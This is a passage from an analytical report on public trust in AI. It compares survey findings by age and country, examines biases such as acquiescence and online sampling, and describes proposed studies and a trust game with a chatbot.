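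But people who fear losing their jobs to AI, like the translator, don't necessarily doubt what it produces. When Gallup asked young workers which work they would trust more, 69 percent chose work done without AI and 28 percent chose work done with its help. Because the question compares AI with people, it can't show how much these workers would rely on AI if they had to. Gallup also didn't ask older workers the same question.

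### Teenagers and the oldest users

Young people's attitudes toward AI vary with age. In Gallup's survey, 56 percent of school students used it at least weekly, compared with 48 percent of young adults. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core*, which draws on the same data, divides the generation at 22 and finds that the younger group uses AI more and is less anxious about it. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 74 percent of school students and 83 percent of young adults thought AI built to finish tasks faster was likely to make learning harder in future.

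This is a further reason to doubt that worried teenagers turning 18 raised the under-30 figure in Pew's series. It doesn't show why the teenagers are calmer. They may worry more once they start looking for work, which would be an age effect, or stay calmer because they grew up with AI at school, which would be a cohort effect. Any cohort effect could change quickly, since the share of students whose school had rules about AI rose from 51 to 74 percent in a single year, and children only a few years apart may be learning to use it under quite different conditions. None of these questions measures trust, and both Pew's surveys and the Melbourne and KPMG study cover only adults, so it is still unknown whether teenagers are more willing than 25-year-olds to depend on a chatbot.

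Pollsters often put everyone over 55 into one group, which can hide differences among older people. In Pew's 2026 figures, concern about AI was 12 points higher among people aged 65 and over than among those aged 50 to 64. Pew's oldest group is also broad, combining people of 66 with people of 90.

Older people who don't use AI also need separating from those who do. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked people of all ages who don't use chatbots why not, and six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. Some of the gap in use is therefore indifference. Among people aged 65 and over who do use chatbots, about half have asked for medical advice, compared with about two in five users under 30. So a man of 70 on a blood thinner is less likely than his granddaughter to use a chatbot at all, but if he does use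 one, he is at least as likely to ask it about medicine. (Emotional support shows the opposite pattern, being much more common among young users.)

### Outside the United States

In October 2025, Edelman asked people in five countries how much they trusted AI. The table shows the percentage in each age group who trusted it.

| Country | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over | Youngest minus oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
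| China | 88 | 86 | 86 | 2 |
| Brazil | 68 | 71 | 60 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 39 | 18 | 41 |
| Germany | 53 | 45 | 29 | 24 |
| United States | 40 | 35 | 23 | 17 |

Country matters more than age in most of these comparisons. Chinese people aged 55 and over were more than twice as likely to trust AI as Americans under 35. The age gap is very large in Britain but far too small to distinguish from zero in China. With about a thousand people per country, split evenly among three age groups, the margin of error for such a gap would be about 8 points, so the gap in Brazil is borderline. Trust there was highest in the middle age group, not the youngest.

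The lack of an age gap in China suggests that youth by itself does not make people trust AI, but there might be more mundane explanations. Since 86 percent of the oldest group there already trust AI, there is little room for the young to trust it more. Edelman's online survey may also have missed the older Chinese people who are least comfortable with technology. Figures on how much the older respondents used AI would make the result easier to interpret.

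The Melbourne and KPMG study by Gillespie and colleagues covers far more countries. Across all of them combined, 51 percent of people aged 18 to 34 were willing to trust AI, compared with 48 percent of those aged 35 to 54 and 38 percent of those 55 and over. Most of the drop is between the two older groups. The 13-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups is small compared with the age gap in AI use, which is about 40 points. Trust varied much more by income than by age, and 69 percent of high earners were willing to trust AI, compared with 32 percent of low earners.

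Even the 13-point age gap may overstate the effect of age, because people in emerging economies trust AI more and the samples there are younger. Suppose that age made no difference within any country, and that 57 percent of people in each of the 17 emerging economies and 39 percent in each of the 30 advanced ones trusted AI. Suppose also that the youngest group made up 45 percent of each emerging sample and 25 percent of each advanced one, while the oldest group made up 20 and 40 percent. Combining the countries would then give 48 percent trust among the young and 43 percent among the old, a 5-point gap that has nothing to do with age. The real age shares vary by country, so the distortion could be larger or smaller. Gillespie and colleagues did check the reverse, whether age explains the difference between emerging and advanced economies, and found that the difference remains after controlling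 for age and education.

Older people also tend to worry more about AI. The website New Space Economy describes a 25-country survey in which people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI in 18 of the countries. In Greece, 59 percent of the older group were mainly concerned, compared with 18 percent of the younger group.

In Ipsos' 2026 survey of global attitudes, by contrast, under-35s were both the most nervous age group and the most excited. Both can be true because Ipsos, unlike Pew, asks about each feeling separately. A student who uses AI every day and worries about finding a job can agree with both statements, while a retired person who seldom thinks about AI may agree with neither. The same pattern would appear if younger people were more prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

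In Edelman's poll, young Americans were 17 points more likely than those aged 55 and over to trust AI, but four months later they were the age group most likely to tell Pew that AI would harm society. Both results can be right because people can worry about AI in general and still be willing to rely on it. Young people's concern may also have grown after Edelman's poll, since Pew recorded an 8-point rise among under-30s between its 2025 and 2026 surveys. It will be unclear whether their trust has also fallen until someone repeats the trust question.

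### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from asking the same people the same questions every year. Some members of Pew's standing panel who took the June 2026 survey probably answered the same question in earlier years, but McClain and Park compare age groups rather than individuals.

With linked answers, a researcher could compare what people said before and after they lost a job, found one or took up chatbots. These events happen to people of the same age in different years, so they give the researcher information beyond age, birth year and survey year. If a 24-year-old's concern fades once he finds steady work, it was probably due to his stage of life. If people born around 2000 are still unusually worried at 40, their worry looks more like a trait of their generation. If people's trust tends to rise before they start using AI more, then much of the link between use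 and trust exists because trust leads to use, whereas the experience explanation assumes that use leads to trust.

Such a panel would have to ask whether people trust AI with particular tasks, such as checking whether two medicines are safe together, because general worry about AI doesn't predict that trust well. It would need teenagers and enough people over 75 to report on separately, including some who are rarely online. Some participants would drop out, and those who dislike computers might do so first, which would make older people appear to be growing more trusting of AI.

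A quicker way to test the experience explanation would be to offer chatbot access and some training to a random half of a group of older non-users, then measure trust in both halves a few months later. Many would turn the offer down. Gottfried and colleagues report that about seven in ten non-users told Pew they were unlikely to try a chatbot in the next year, so the result would apply mainly to people who were willing to try one.

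## Why trust in AI differs between countries

Trust in AI differs more between countries than between age groups. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, Gillespie and colleagues found that 79 percent of Nigerians and 25 percent of Finns were willing to trust AI, a wider gap than even Britain's 41-point gap between young and old. A country's level of trust is more closely related to people's confidence in the safeguards around AI than to the benefits they expect from it, but nobody has shown that this confidence causes the trust. Part of the gap between richer and poorer countries may also come from the kinds of people online surveys reach.

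### Excitement and nervousness

In its latest AI Monitor, a survey of 32 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that 83 percent of people in China and 26 percent in Canada were excited about AI products. Ipsos also asks whether AI makes people nervous, and the answers are not simply the reverse of those about excitement.

| Country | Excited, % | Nervous, % | Smallest possible share who are both, % |
|---|---|---|---|
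| India | 79 | 63 | 42 |
| Thailand | 77 | 61 | 38 |
| Malaysia | 71 | 53 | 24 |
| Singapore | 61 | 58 | 19 |
| New Zealand | 40 | 65 | 5 |
| Australia | 36 | 67 | 3 |

The last column is calculated from the two shares. In India they add up to 142 percent, so at least 42 percent of respondents must have said they were both excited and nervous. Indians are more than twice as likely as Australians to be excited about AI, but almost as likely to be nervous. Japan is below average on both feelings, so ranking countries on a single scale from enthusiastic to sceptical makes little sense.

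*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey that asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned, 16 percent were more excited and 42 percent felt both equally. The share who were mainly concerned ranged from 16 percent in South Korea to 50 percent in the United States and Italy. No more than three in ten people in any country were mainly excited.

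In Pew's survey, 55 percent of Japanese people and 39 percent of Indians said they were equally concerned and excited about AI. That answer can describe someone with strong feelings both ways or someone with hardly any feelings about AI. Ipsos finds that Indians tend to have both feelings and Japanese people tend to have neither.

Even when surveys ask the same type of question, a country's reported level of worry depends on which answers researchers count as worried. Gillespie and colleagues report that 70 percent of people in Japan were worried about AI, which seems to contradict Ipsos, but they counted everyone who was at least "moderately" worried, the middle option on a five-point scale.

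### Advanced and emerging economies

The 18-point gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies is a difference between two averages, and countries within each group vary widely. Gillespie and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of people in India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were willing to trust AI. Without those six countries, the average for emerging economies falls from 57 to about 50 percent, and the gap shrinks to 11 points. The two groups also overlap. In Norway, an advanced economy, 54 percent of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 41 percent in Poland, an emerging one.

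People in emerging economies trust AI more than people in advanced economies do, and more of them have experienced or seen its benefits (82 percent, compared with 65 percent). Concern about AI's risks doesn't explain the difference in trust, because it was almost identical in the two groups, at 78 and 79 percent. The researchers suggest that AI can fill gaps in poorer countries, for example where doctors are scarce.

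The gap remains after controlling for age and education, but these controls work less well when a sample includes few people from a particular group. In the Indian sample, 87 percent of people had a degree, so about 130 people represented the hundreds of millions of adults without one.

Pew's survey gives a reason to worry about this. It interviewed people face to face in India, Nigeria, Brazil and several other emerging economies, and by telephone in most of the richer ones. Twenty-three countries appear in both studies. The medians for those countries look like this:

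| Measure | 9 emerging economies, % | 14 advanced economies, % |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI (Gillespie and colleagues) | 55 | 38 |
| More concerned than excited (Poushter and colleagues) | 33 | 37 |
| More excited than concerned (Poushter and colleagues) | 16 | 16 |

The gap is therefore large for trust, small for concern and absent for excitement. This could be because the studies asked different questions, since people can be uneasy about AI in daily life and still be willing to depend on it. Brazil may be an example, as 55 percent of respondents there were willing to trust AI in one study and 48 percent were mainly concerned about it in the other.

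The surveys must also have sampled different kinds of people. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 92 percent of Indian respondents used AI at least every few months. A few months later, Poushter and colleagues found that only 46 percent of Indian adults had heard even a little about it. The two figures can't both be right for India as a whole. The 92 percent figure comes from an online survey and probably describes educated Indians who are often online. Nobody knows whether other Indians would trust AI as readily once they came across it.

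### Four routes to trust

Gillespie and colleagues tried to explain trust with a structural equation model, a set of linked equations that estimates several relationships at once. In the model, four routes lead to trust, and trust leads to acceptance, meaning approval of AI's use in society. Each number below gives the strength of a link with the other routes held constant, and zero means no link.

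| Route | What it covers | Link with trust | Direct link with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Belief that rules and safeguards are adequate; confidence in those who develop and use AI | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Benefits | Gains people expect from AI | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Knowledge | Training, skill and understanding of AI | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Risks | Concern about harm from AI | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The link between trust and acceptance is 0.43. Institutions are linked to acceptance both through trust (0.62 × 0.43) and directly (0.17), for a total of about 0.44. The total for benefits is 0.32. Institutions therefore matter most for both trust and acceptance, but their lead is much smaller for acceptance.

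In this model, the direct link between living in an emerging economy and accepting AI was no more than 0.03. Differences in what people believe about AI and the institutions around it therefore account for almost all of the large gap in acceptance between the two groups of countries. The model can't show why those beliefs differ.

The survey also can't show that confidence in institutions causes trust in AI, as Gillespie and colleagues warn. They measured everything once, in the same questionnaire, and chose to model confidence as leading to trust. A model in which trust leads to confidence might fit the same answers just as well. For example, someone who likes a chatbot may assume that somebody competent has checked it.

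Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. In the study, 83 percent of people knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, yet 43 percent rated the safeguards as adequate. So at least 26 percent rated the safeguards as adequate without knowing of any such rules. Their answers may express a general feeling that AI is well managed, which is close to trust.

The wording adds to the problem, because one of the four statements about safeguards was that there are enough of them "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI. Someone who is comfortable with AI will tend to agree, whatever the law is. This overlap between the statement and trust itself may be one reason the model accounts for 79 percent of the variation in trust, which is very high for a survey of attitudes.

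The model also combines people from all 47 countries. If Nigerians tend to be high on both confidence and trust and Finns low on both, the combined data would show a strong link between the two even if, within each country, more confident people were no more trusting than others. That link would reflect a difference between Nigeria and Finland, and it would give no reason to think that reassuring one Finn about AI law would make him trust a chatbot.

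### Confidence or expected benefits?

Gillespie and colleagues published national averages that allow a simple comparison of the institutional and economic explanations. In the correlations below, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Correlation of a country's average trust with | 30 advanced economies | 17 emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI safeguards are adequate | 0.73 | 0.94 |
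| Expected benefits of AI | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Comparing Chile with China suggests that ratings of AI safeguards explain these figures better than expected benefits do. Chile averaged 4.0 on the seven-point trust scale and China 5.0, and their ratings of AI safeguards differed in the same direction, at 4.0 and 5.2. Chileans expected slightly more benefit from AI than Chinese people did, averaging 3.9 on a five-point scale against 3.7, so Chile should be at least as trusting if expected benefits were the main cause of trust. Results in Colombia and Argentina were similar to Chile's.

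This is evidence against the view that people in poorer countries trust AI simply because they see it as a way to get ahead. It is weaker evidence for the role of institutions, because the overlap between the questions affects national averages too. Trust and confidence could also rise together if people in some countries are more inclined to agree with statements or choose high numbers. But this habit should also have raised expected benefits, which were measured in the same questionnaire.

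### Countries that are similarly rich

Comparing rich countries with one another removes much of the influence of poverty and fast growth. The table uses percentages from the Melbourne and KPMG study.

| Country | Willing to trust AI | Use AI at least every few months | Think safeguards are adequate | Think benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 54 | 71 | 51 | 45 |
| Singapore | 50 | 73 | 52 | 47 |
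| South Korea | 44 | 61 | 37 | 49 |
| Canada | 34 | 50 | 27 | 32 |
| Japan | 28 | 50 | 23 | 41 |
| Finland | 25 | 55 | 23 | 32 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so chance could explain the order of Norway and Singapore and the order of Japan and Finland, but not the gaps between the top and the bottom.

Norway and Singapore are the most trusting of AI even though incomes there are well above Japan's, so wealth itself does not explain why people are wary of it. Differences in how much people expect to benefit from AI explain some of the pattern, but not the results for Japan, where people are more likely than Canadians to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks but less likely to trust it.

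Experience with AI explains the differences somewhat better. The two countries that trust AI most also use it most, although Finns use it a little more than Canadians do and trust it less. Hungary is harder to explain this way. Only 19 percent of Hungarians had training in AI, the lowest rate in the study, and only half used AI at least every few months, but 54 percent were willing to trust it.

Across these six countries, trust in AI corresponds most closely to confidence in safeguards. Most people in Singapore and Norway also had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest, whereas at least half of people in Japan had little.

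The source of this confidence is unclear. Finland belongs to the European Union, which has passed the most comprehensive AI law of any jurisdiction in the study. Norway is outside the EU, yet Norwegians were more than twice as likely as Finns to call the safeguards adequate. The EU law was new when the survey took place, and few Europeans knew about it. In Norway, 32 percent of people had heard of some law or policy on AI, compared with less than 17 percent in most advanced economies. Norwegians may be more confident because more of them have heard that rules exist, even if the rules are no stricter.

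The pairs are also hard to explain by broad cultural differences. Norway and Finland are both Nordic welfare states, but their levels of trust in AI are nearly at opposite ends of the range for rich countries. Japan and South Korea share much cultural history, but the share of people who trust AI is 16 points higher in South Korea. A cultural explanation would have to identify something that differs between these neighbours.

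### The decline since 2022

An explanation of national differences in trust should also help explain why trust changes over time. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 percent. It fell in 12 of the countries, including Japan, where it halved from 43 to 21 percent. The share who felt worried rose from 49 to 62 percent.

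The order of the countries hardly changed between 2022 and 2024. Their average scores for willingness to rely on AI in the two years have a correlation of 0.92, with India and China at the top both times and Finland near the bottom. The differences between countries therefore probably have a fairly lasting cause, as the cultural explanation predicts, although two years is a short time over which to test this. Trust also fell in most of the countries at once, so the decline looks like a period effect.

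The researchers attribute the fall in trust to the mistakes people saw as they used AI more, particularly generative AI, but trust did not fall furthest where use at work grew fastest. Across the 17 countries, the correlation between the change in willingness to rely on AI and the change in employees' use of AI at work is almost exactly zero. In Japan, where trust fell furthest, the share of employees using AI at work rose only from 49 to 51 percent. In the United States it rose from 37 to 66 percent, and trust fell by less than half as much. These figures leave out use outside work, however, and people who never use AI may still hear about its errors. The comparison over time covers AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and AI in general, but not generative AI, which the 2022 survey didn't ask about.

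Although institutional confidence is a good predictor of which countries trust AI, changes in that confidence don't explain the decline in trust well either. In Japan, the average rating of AI safeguards rose slightly while trust dropped. In South Korea, the rating rose from 3.4 to 4.0 on the seven-point scale, but willingness to rely on AI stayed at 4.1. Across all 17 countries, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in trust is 0.30, or 0.50 without Japan. With so few countries, neither figure is precise.

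Another long-running survey found the opposite trend. Stanford HAI reports, using Ipsos data, that the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, the balance of benefits over risks worsened in all four countries between 2022 and 2024. Ipsos asks about products and services that use AI, which may bring to mind a helpful app, while a third of the people in the Melbourne and KPMG comparison were thinking about software that helps decide whom to hire. Opinions of these two uses could have moved in opposite directions.

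### Does culture explain the rest?

Research on culture and AI mostly compares China with the United States. Ge and colleagues found that Chinese and European American respondents differed not only in whether they wanted AI to have feelings, but also in how they wanted it to relate to people. Fifty-nine percent of Chinese respondents preferred an AI that also needs care from people, compared with 17 percent of European Americans. Fifty-two percent of Chinese respondents wanted an AI that interacts with people on its own terms, compared with 20 percent of European Americans.

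Differences between the three groups accounted for 17 percent of the variation in how much people valued a sense of connection with AI, but only 5 percent of the variation in how much they valued control over it. In these data, culture would explain little of the variation in trust if trust depended mainly on wanting less control, but could explain more if it depended on wanting connection.

*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) also compares the two countries and finds more negative attitudes toward chatbots and voice assistants in the US. It attributes the difference to technological animism, the belief that a machine can have a soul or spirit. People who hold this belief may find it easier to see a chatbot as a companion, whereas a humanlike machine may threaten Westerners' sense of what makes people special.

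According to the study, many other East Asian cultures share this animist belief, so if animism produced trust, Japanese people should trust AI about as much as Chinese people do. But in the Melbourne and KPMG study, 28 percent of Japanese people were willing to trust it, compared with 68 percent of Chinese people.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports how humanlike a chatbot seemed to 1,100 people in ten countries. The countries fell into two clusters. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot as more humanlike, with an average score of 3.98, than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, who averaged 3.29. Because Japan and South Korea were in the same cluster as the United States and Germany, the split looks more like one between richer and poorer countries than one between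 East and West. Experience with chatbots doesn't seem to explain it, since heavy and light users gave similar answers.

That study also compared the scores with a measure of each country's cultural distance from the US. The correlation was 0.52, but with only ten countries, chance would produce one at least that strong about one time in eight. The chatbot study found no division between East and West, but there may be one for robots. Ge and colleagues cite research in which Germans and Americans held a more human-centred view of a humanoid robot's mind than Koreans and Japanese did.

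Culture may also affect what people mean by trust. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, surveyed 157 people from 25 African countries who work with or study AI. They point out that Yoruba speakers translate trust with a word closer to dependability, and Tswana speakers with one for the expectation that others will behave responsibly. Western philosophers usually hold that trust requires some evidence that the trusted party is competent, but in the African relational ethics the researchers describe, a person needs only to believe that the other party will act in their best interest and try to meet their expectations.

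A Finn who doubts a chatbot's accuracy might say he doesn't trust it, while a Nigerian with the same doubts might say she does because she believes its makers mean well. Nobody has tested whether this difference in what people mean by trust affects the Nigerian results. The African respondents came mostly through workshops on trust and AI, and 90 percent of them had degrees, so they don't represent the general public of any country.

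Their trust depended on the task, as it does elsewhere. They trusted AI more with information about weather, industry or vehicles than with information about people.

### Differences within countries and among migrants

Attitudes toward AI can also differ more within a country than between countries. Poushter and colleagues found that 46 percent of Israelis under 35 were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 15 percent of those aged 50 and over. This 31-point gap is wider than the 20-point gap between the most excited of the 25 countries, Israel (29 percent), and the least excited, Canada (9 percent). In many countries, women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned. People with less education were also generally more concerned, while people who were online almost constantly were more excited.

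Comparing groups within one country can help test explanations because the groups live under the same national government. In the study by Ge and colleagues, for example, African Americans valued connection with AI more than European Americans did and less than Chinese respondents did. Researchers also find that some regions of China are more individualistic than others, so comparing them could test the cultural explanation.

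Migrants would be an even better test, because they change institutions but keep at least part of their upbringing. Good studies of migrants' trust in AI are hard to find. The closest is the African survey, in which 96 people worked in their native country, 15 in another African country and 46 outside Africa. Amugongo and colleagues found that people's concerns about AI, their distrust of some uses and the principles they thought important all varied with whether they had moved.

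This suggests that where someone grew up does not fix their attitude to AI. But people who go abroad to work in technology may have thought differently before they left. They may also have more education or better jobs, and either could change how they see AI. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they couldn't tell what moving had changed.

### A study that could separate the explanations

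In a better migrant study, researchers would interview people before they move and again some years later. For example, they could follow Japanese people planning to move to Singapore and similar people who had applied to go but stayed in Japan. If the movers came to trust AI about as much as Singaporeans do, while those who stayed did not change, something about life in Singapore would be responsible. If both groups kept their old views, upbringing would be the better explanation. Interviewing the migrants' children would show whether families pass on these attitudes.

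Life in Singapore differs from life in Japan in more than its regulators, so researchers would also need to change one thing at a time. They could do this with an experiment inside a survey. People in each country would read about a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, with some details varied at random:

- whether an independent medical regulator has tested it and can fine its maker
- whether it would save the user money and time
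- whether it takes the initiative, for example by asking about other tablets, or only answers what the user types

Participants would then say whether they would follow the chatbot's advice about a blood thinner and a painkiller. Because they would be randomly assigned to read about the regulator or not, neither group would be fonder of AI at the start, which removes the main weakness of the four-route model. If learning about a regulator raised trust as much in Japan as in Singapore, but Japanese participants assumed there was no regulator when the description didn't mention one, that would be good evidence for the institutional explanation. If Chinese participants trusted the chatbot more when it took the initiative and Canadian participants trusted it less, culture would have a role that existing surveys can't show.

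The same experiment should include a question on what people assume about the chatbot when its description leaves out details. Without that question, a Norwegian who already assumes that a regulator has tested the product would seem not to care about regulators.

Such a study would need larger samples than researchers use now. With 1,000 people in a country, half of whom read about a regulator, the margin of error for the regulator's effect on the share willing to follow the advice is about 6 percentage points. With 4,000 people it is about 3, but for the difference in the effect between two countries with 4,000 people each in the sample, it is more than 4. In India and Nigeria, interviewers would also have to reach people who are rarely online, because existing studies of trust have mostly missed them.

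## Do survey answers match what people do?

In experiments that record what people do, countries and age groups mostly differ less than they do in surveys. People in Japan, for example, report little trust in AI, but in one experiment they were as ready as Americans to risk money on it. Habits in answering surveys explain some of the difference in reported trust between countries, and online sampling may explain half or more of the gap between emerging and advanced economies.

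### The habit of agreeing

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, raises the figures for opposite feelings at the same time. Suppose that in each of two countries, 60 percent of people are excited about AI and 40 percent are nervous. Everyone in the first country answers honestly, but one person in five in the second agrees with every statement. A survey of the second country would find 68 percent excited (the 20 percent who always agree, plus 60 percent of everyone else) and 52 percent nervous. The second country would seem both more excited and more nervous than the first, although people in the two countries feel the same.

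Subtracting nervousness from excitement removes the inflation, because the people who always agree add 20 points to both figures. But it also understates the real difference between the two feelings. The honest country scores 20 points, while the other scores 16 because the fifth of its people who always agree contribute nothing to the score.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, can't fully explain why more Indians than Australians say they are excited about AI. In Ipsos' 2026 survey of global attitudes, 79 percent of Indians and 36 percent of Australians were excited about AI, while 63 percent of Indians and 67 percent of Australians were nervous. If Indians felt the same as Australians and were only more likely to agree, two-thirds of them would have to agree with every statement to bring excitement up to 79 percent. Nervousness among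 Indians would then be 89 percent instead of 63.

Habitual agreement could still explain part of the gap in excitement between India and Australia. At least 42 percent of Indians said they were both excited and nervous. Some of them presumably meant it, but if all 42 percent were agreeing out of habit and we exclude them, 64 percent of the remaining Indians would be excited. The same correction gives 34 percent in Australia, so the gap would fall from 43 points to 30. It would fall further if more than 42 percent of Indians agreed with both statements, which the published totals allow.

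Rating scales can also produce opinions that people would not have volunteered. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 75 percent of the 1,100 people who talked to a chatbot in ten countries rated it as conscious when a question offered them that option. When asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness, while 32 percent mentioned how the conversation flowed.

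### Scales, compatriots and political caution

Whether people choose or avoid the ends of a scale affects a country's average score more than the share who are willing to trust AI, because the Melbourne and KPMG study counts a 5 and a 7 equally as willing. A preference for the middle of the scale does affect that share. Suppose that in each of two countries, 60 percent of the people who take a side are willing to trust AI. If 10 percent of all respondents choose the middle in one country and 40 percent do in the other, the shares counted as willing are 54 and 36 percent. That 18-point gap is as wide as the one between emerging and advanced economies, and it comes entirely from use of the middle answer.

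People may also judge themselves against those around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) studied this in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* Experts agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic, or group-focused, than North Americans, but ordinary questionnaires did not show this difference. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed whom participants compared themselves with. People from different cultural backgrounds also differed more when they lived in the same country than when they lived in different countries, presumably because those in the same country compared themselves with the same neighbours.

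This bias hides differences between groups. A Finn surrounded by sceptics may call himself fairly willing to trust AI, while a Nigerian who is just as willing may call herself cautious because her friends use it more than she does. So the real gap between Finland and Nigeria could be wider than the 54 points in the Melbourne study. The age gap could be wider too, if people of 70 compare themselves with others their age.

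People in some countries may also think it unwise to criticise officials to a stranger, which can distort their answers to questions about government. Researchers can estimate how common this is with a list experiment. They give a random half of the participants three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "the government regulates AI well". Everyone reports only *how many* statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their answer to the sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.4, about 60 percent agree with the sensitive statement. If 80 percent agree when asked directly, about 20 percent of people probably said they agreed out of caution.

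This kind of caution should distort answers about AI safeguards more than answers about whether a chatbot gives good advice. Chinese respondents report high confidence in safeguards and high trust in AI. If they exaggerate their confidence, the link between confidence and trust across countries is weaker than it looks.

### Translation and measurement invariance

Even a correctly translated question about trust can bring different things to mind, such as dependability for a Yoruba speaker and accuracy for a Finn. It then lacks measurement invariance. To test for this, researchers need several questions about the same attitude, such as whether people would follow an AI system's advice, let it act unsupervised or recommend it to a friend. They check three conditions, each stricter than the one before:

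- The questions belong together in every country, so that people who score high on one tend to score high on the others (configural invariance).
- A given rise in trust raises the answer to each question by the same amount in every country (metric invariance).
- People with the same level of trust give the same answer, on average, whichever country they live in (scalar invariance).

If only the first two hold, researchers can compare how strongly trust is linked to something else, such as use of AI, but they can't compare average trust. Suppose Nigerians and Finns with the same overall trust differ by a full point when asked whether AI companies mean well. That question would then be measuring something besides trust in at least one of the countries, and it would create a gap between the averages.

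Few tests of this kind have been published for trust in AI, and it is unknown how much of the difference between Nigeria and Finland would pass one. Polls usually report answers to a single question, which cannot be tested this way.

One remedy that works even for a single question is an anchoring vignette, in which everyone rates the same imaginary person. For example, the survey could describe a woman who follows a chatbot's advice about headache tablets but asks a doctor about anything more serious. If Finns on average rate her trust at 3 on a seven-point scale and Nigerians rate it at 5, a 5 from a Nigerian means about the same as a 3 from a Finn. Researchers can then use this difference to adjust people's ratings of themselves.

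### Who answers online surveys

Online panels in emerging economies mostly reach educated people in cities, and adjusting their answers doesn't account for the people who never took the survey. The effect on the 18-point gap in trust depends on how those people would have answered.

People in emerging economies are probably more willing to trust AI than people in advanced ones, but the gap is perhaps a third to a half of its published size. The published figures are 57 percent in emerging economies and 39 percent in advanced ones. Suppose the survey panels represent only half of adults in emerging economies but nearly all adults in advanced ones. For the gap to disappear, only 21 percent of the unrepresented half could be willing to trust AI, which is lower than in Finland and seems unlikely. However, the unrepresented people are mostly poorer, and only 32 percent of low earners in the Melbourne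 study were willing to trust AI. If the same share of the unrepresented half were willing, trust in emerging economies would be about 45 percent and the gap would be about 6 percentage points. If 40 percent of them were willing, the gap would be about 10 points.

Comparing similar people in different countries can even reverse the order of the countries. National polls find much more enthusiasm for AI in India than in the US, but Alkhamees, Alfageeh and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier survey of computing students in which Americans were less sceptical than Indians that AI could match the output of a highly competent person. This suggests that the large gap in the polls may not apply to everyone, though it doesn't show that the polls are wrong about the public, because computing students aren't typical of either country.

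Alkhamees and colleagues gave the same survey to computing students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan. Saudi women trusted AI less than Saudi men did, but the researchers saw no noticeable difference between men and women in the other two countries. Earlier research in the United States had found that women studying computing trusted AI more than men did. The researchers point out that Saudi students learn in gender-segregated settings, unlike the students in Kuwait and Jordan. Trust also varied with how fluent the students were in English. A national average for any of these countries would therefore depend on how many women and how many fluent English speakers took part.

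### Using AI without trusting it

In Ipsos' 2026 survey, 63 percent of people said they used AI tools they didn't always trust. Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway* reports that two in three AI users said they didn't trust the tools. Even so, 53 percent liked using them at work and 73 percent for personal tasks.

Whether people check an AI tool's answers is a better measure of trust than whether they use the tool, because someone who doesn't check has more to lose if an answer is wrong. In the 2026 survey, 31 percent of people said they trusted AI tools enough not to check the tools' work. The share was 63 percent in India and 15 percent in Canada.

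The habit of agreeing could account for much of this 48-point gap. If the 42 percent of Indians who might have been agreeing out of habit did the same here, the remaining 21 points of India's 63 percent would come from the other 58 percent of people, which is 36 percent of that group. Even after this harsh correction, and with none for Canada, Indians would be more than twice as likely as Canadians to skip checking. But these are self-reports, and someone who says he checks may only glance at the answer.

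How carefully people check also depends on the answer they get. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, cites research showing that people look less closely at an AI system's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. If the man on the blood thinner already believes that ibuprofen is safe for him, he may accept a "yes" but look up a "no". He could truthfully say in a survey that he sometimes checks, but that answer wouldn't show when he does.

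### A trust game with a chatbot

Economists often measure trust with a game played for real money. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* used one in its second experiment, with 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants first chatted for at least four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about everyday subjects such as food. They then played a single round:

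1. The participant received 100 points, worth a cash bonus.
2. The participant chose how many points to send to the AI system and kept the rest.
3. The researchers tripled the points sent.
4. The AI system chose how many of the tripled points to give back.

Someone who sends 60 points keeps 40, and the AI system then has 180. The person finishes with 130 points if the system returns half of that, and 40 if it returns nothing. Sending points leaves the person better off only if the system returns more than a third of what it holds. The researchers told participants that the AI system would try to earn as many points as it could, and that how it would decide was unknown.

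The number of points sent measures trust in roughly Mayer and colleagues' sense, because the participant has something to lose and can't control what happens next. But the risk in the game is that the AI system will be selfish. Someone who asks a chatbot about medicines is usually more worried that it will be wrong, and the game doesn't measure trust in its accuracy.

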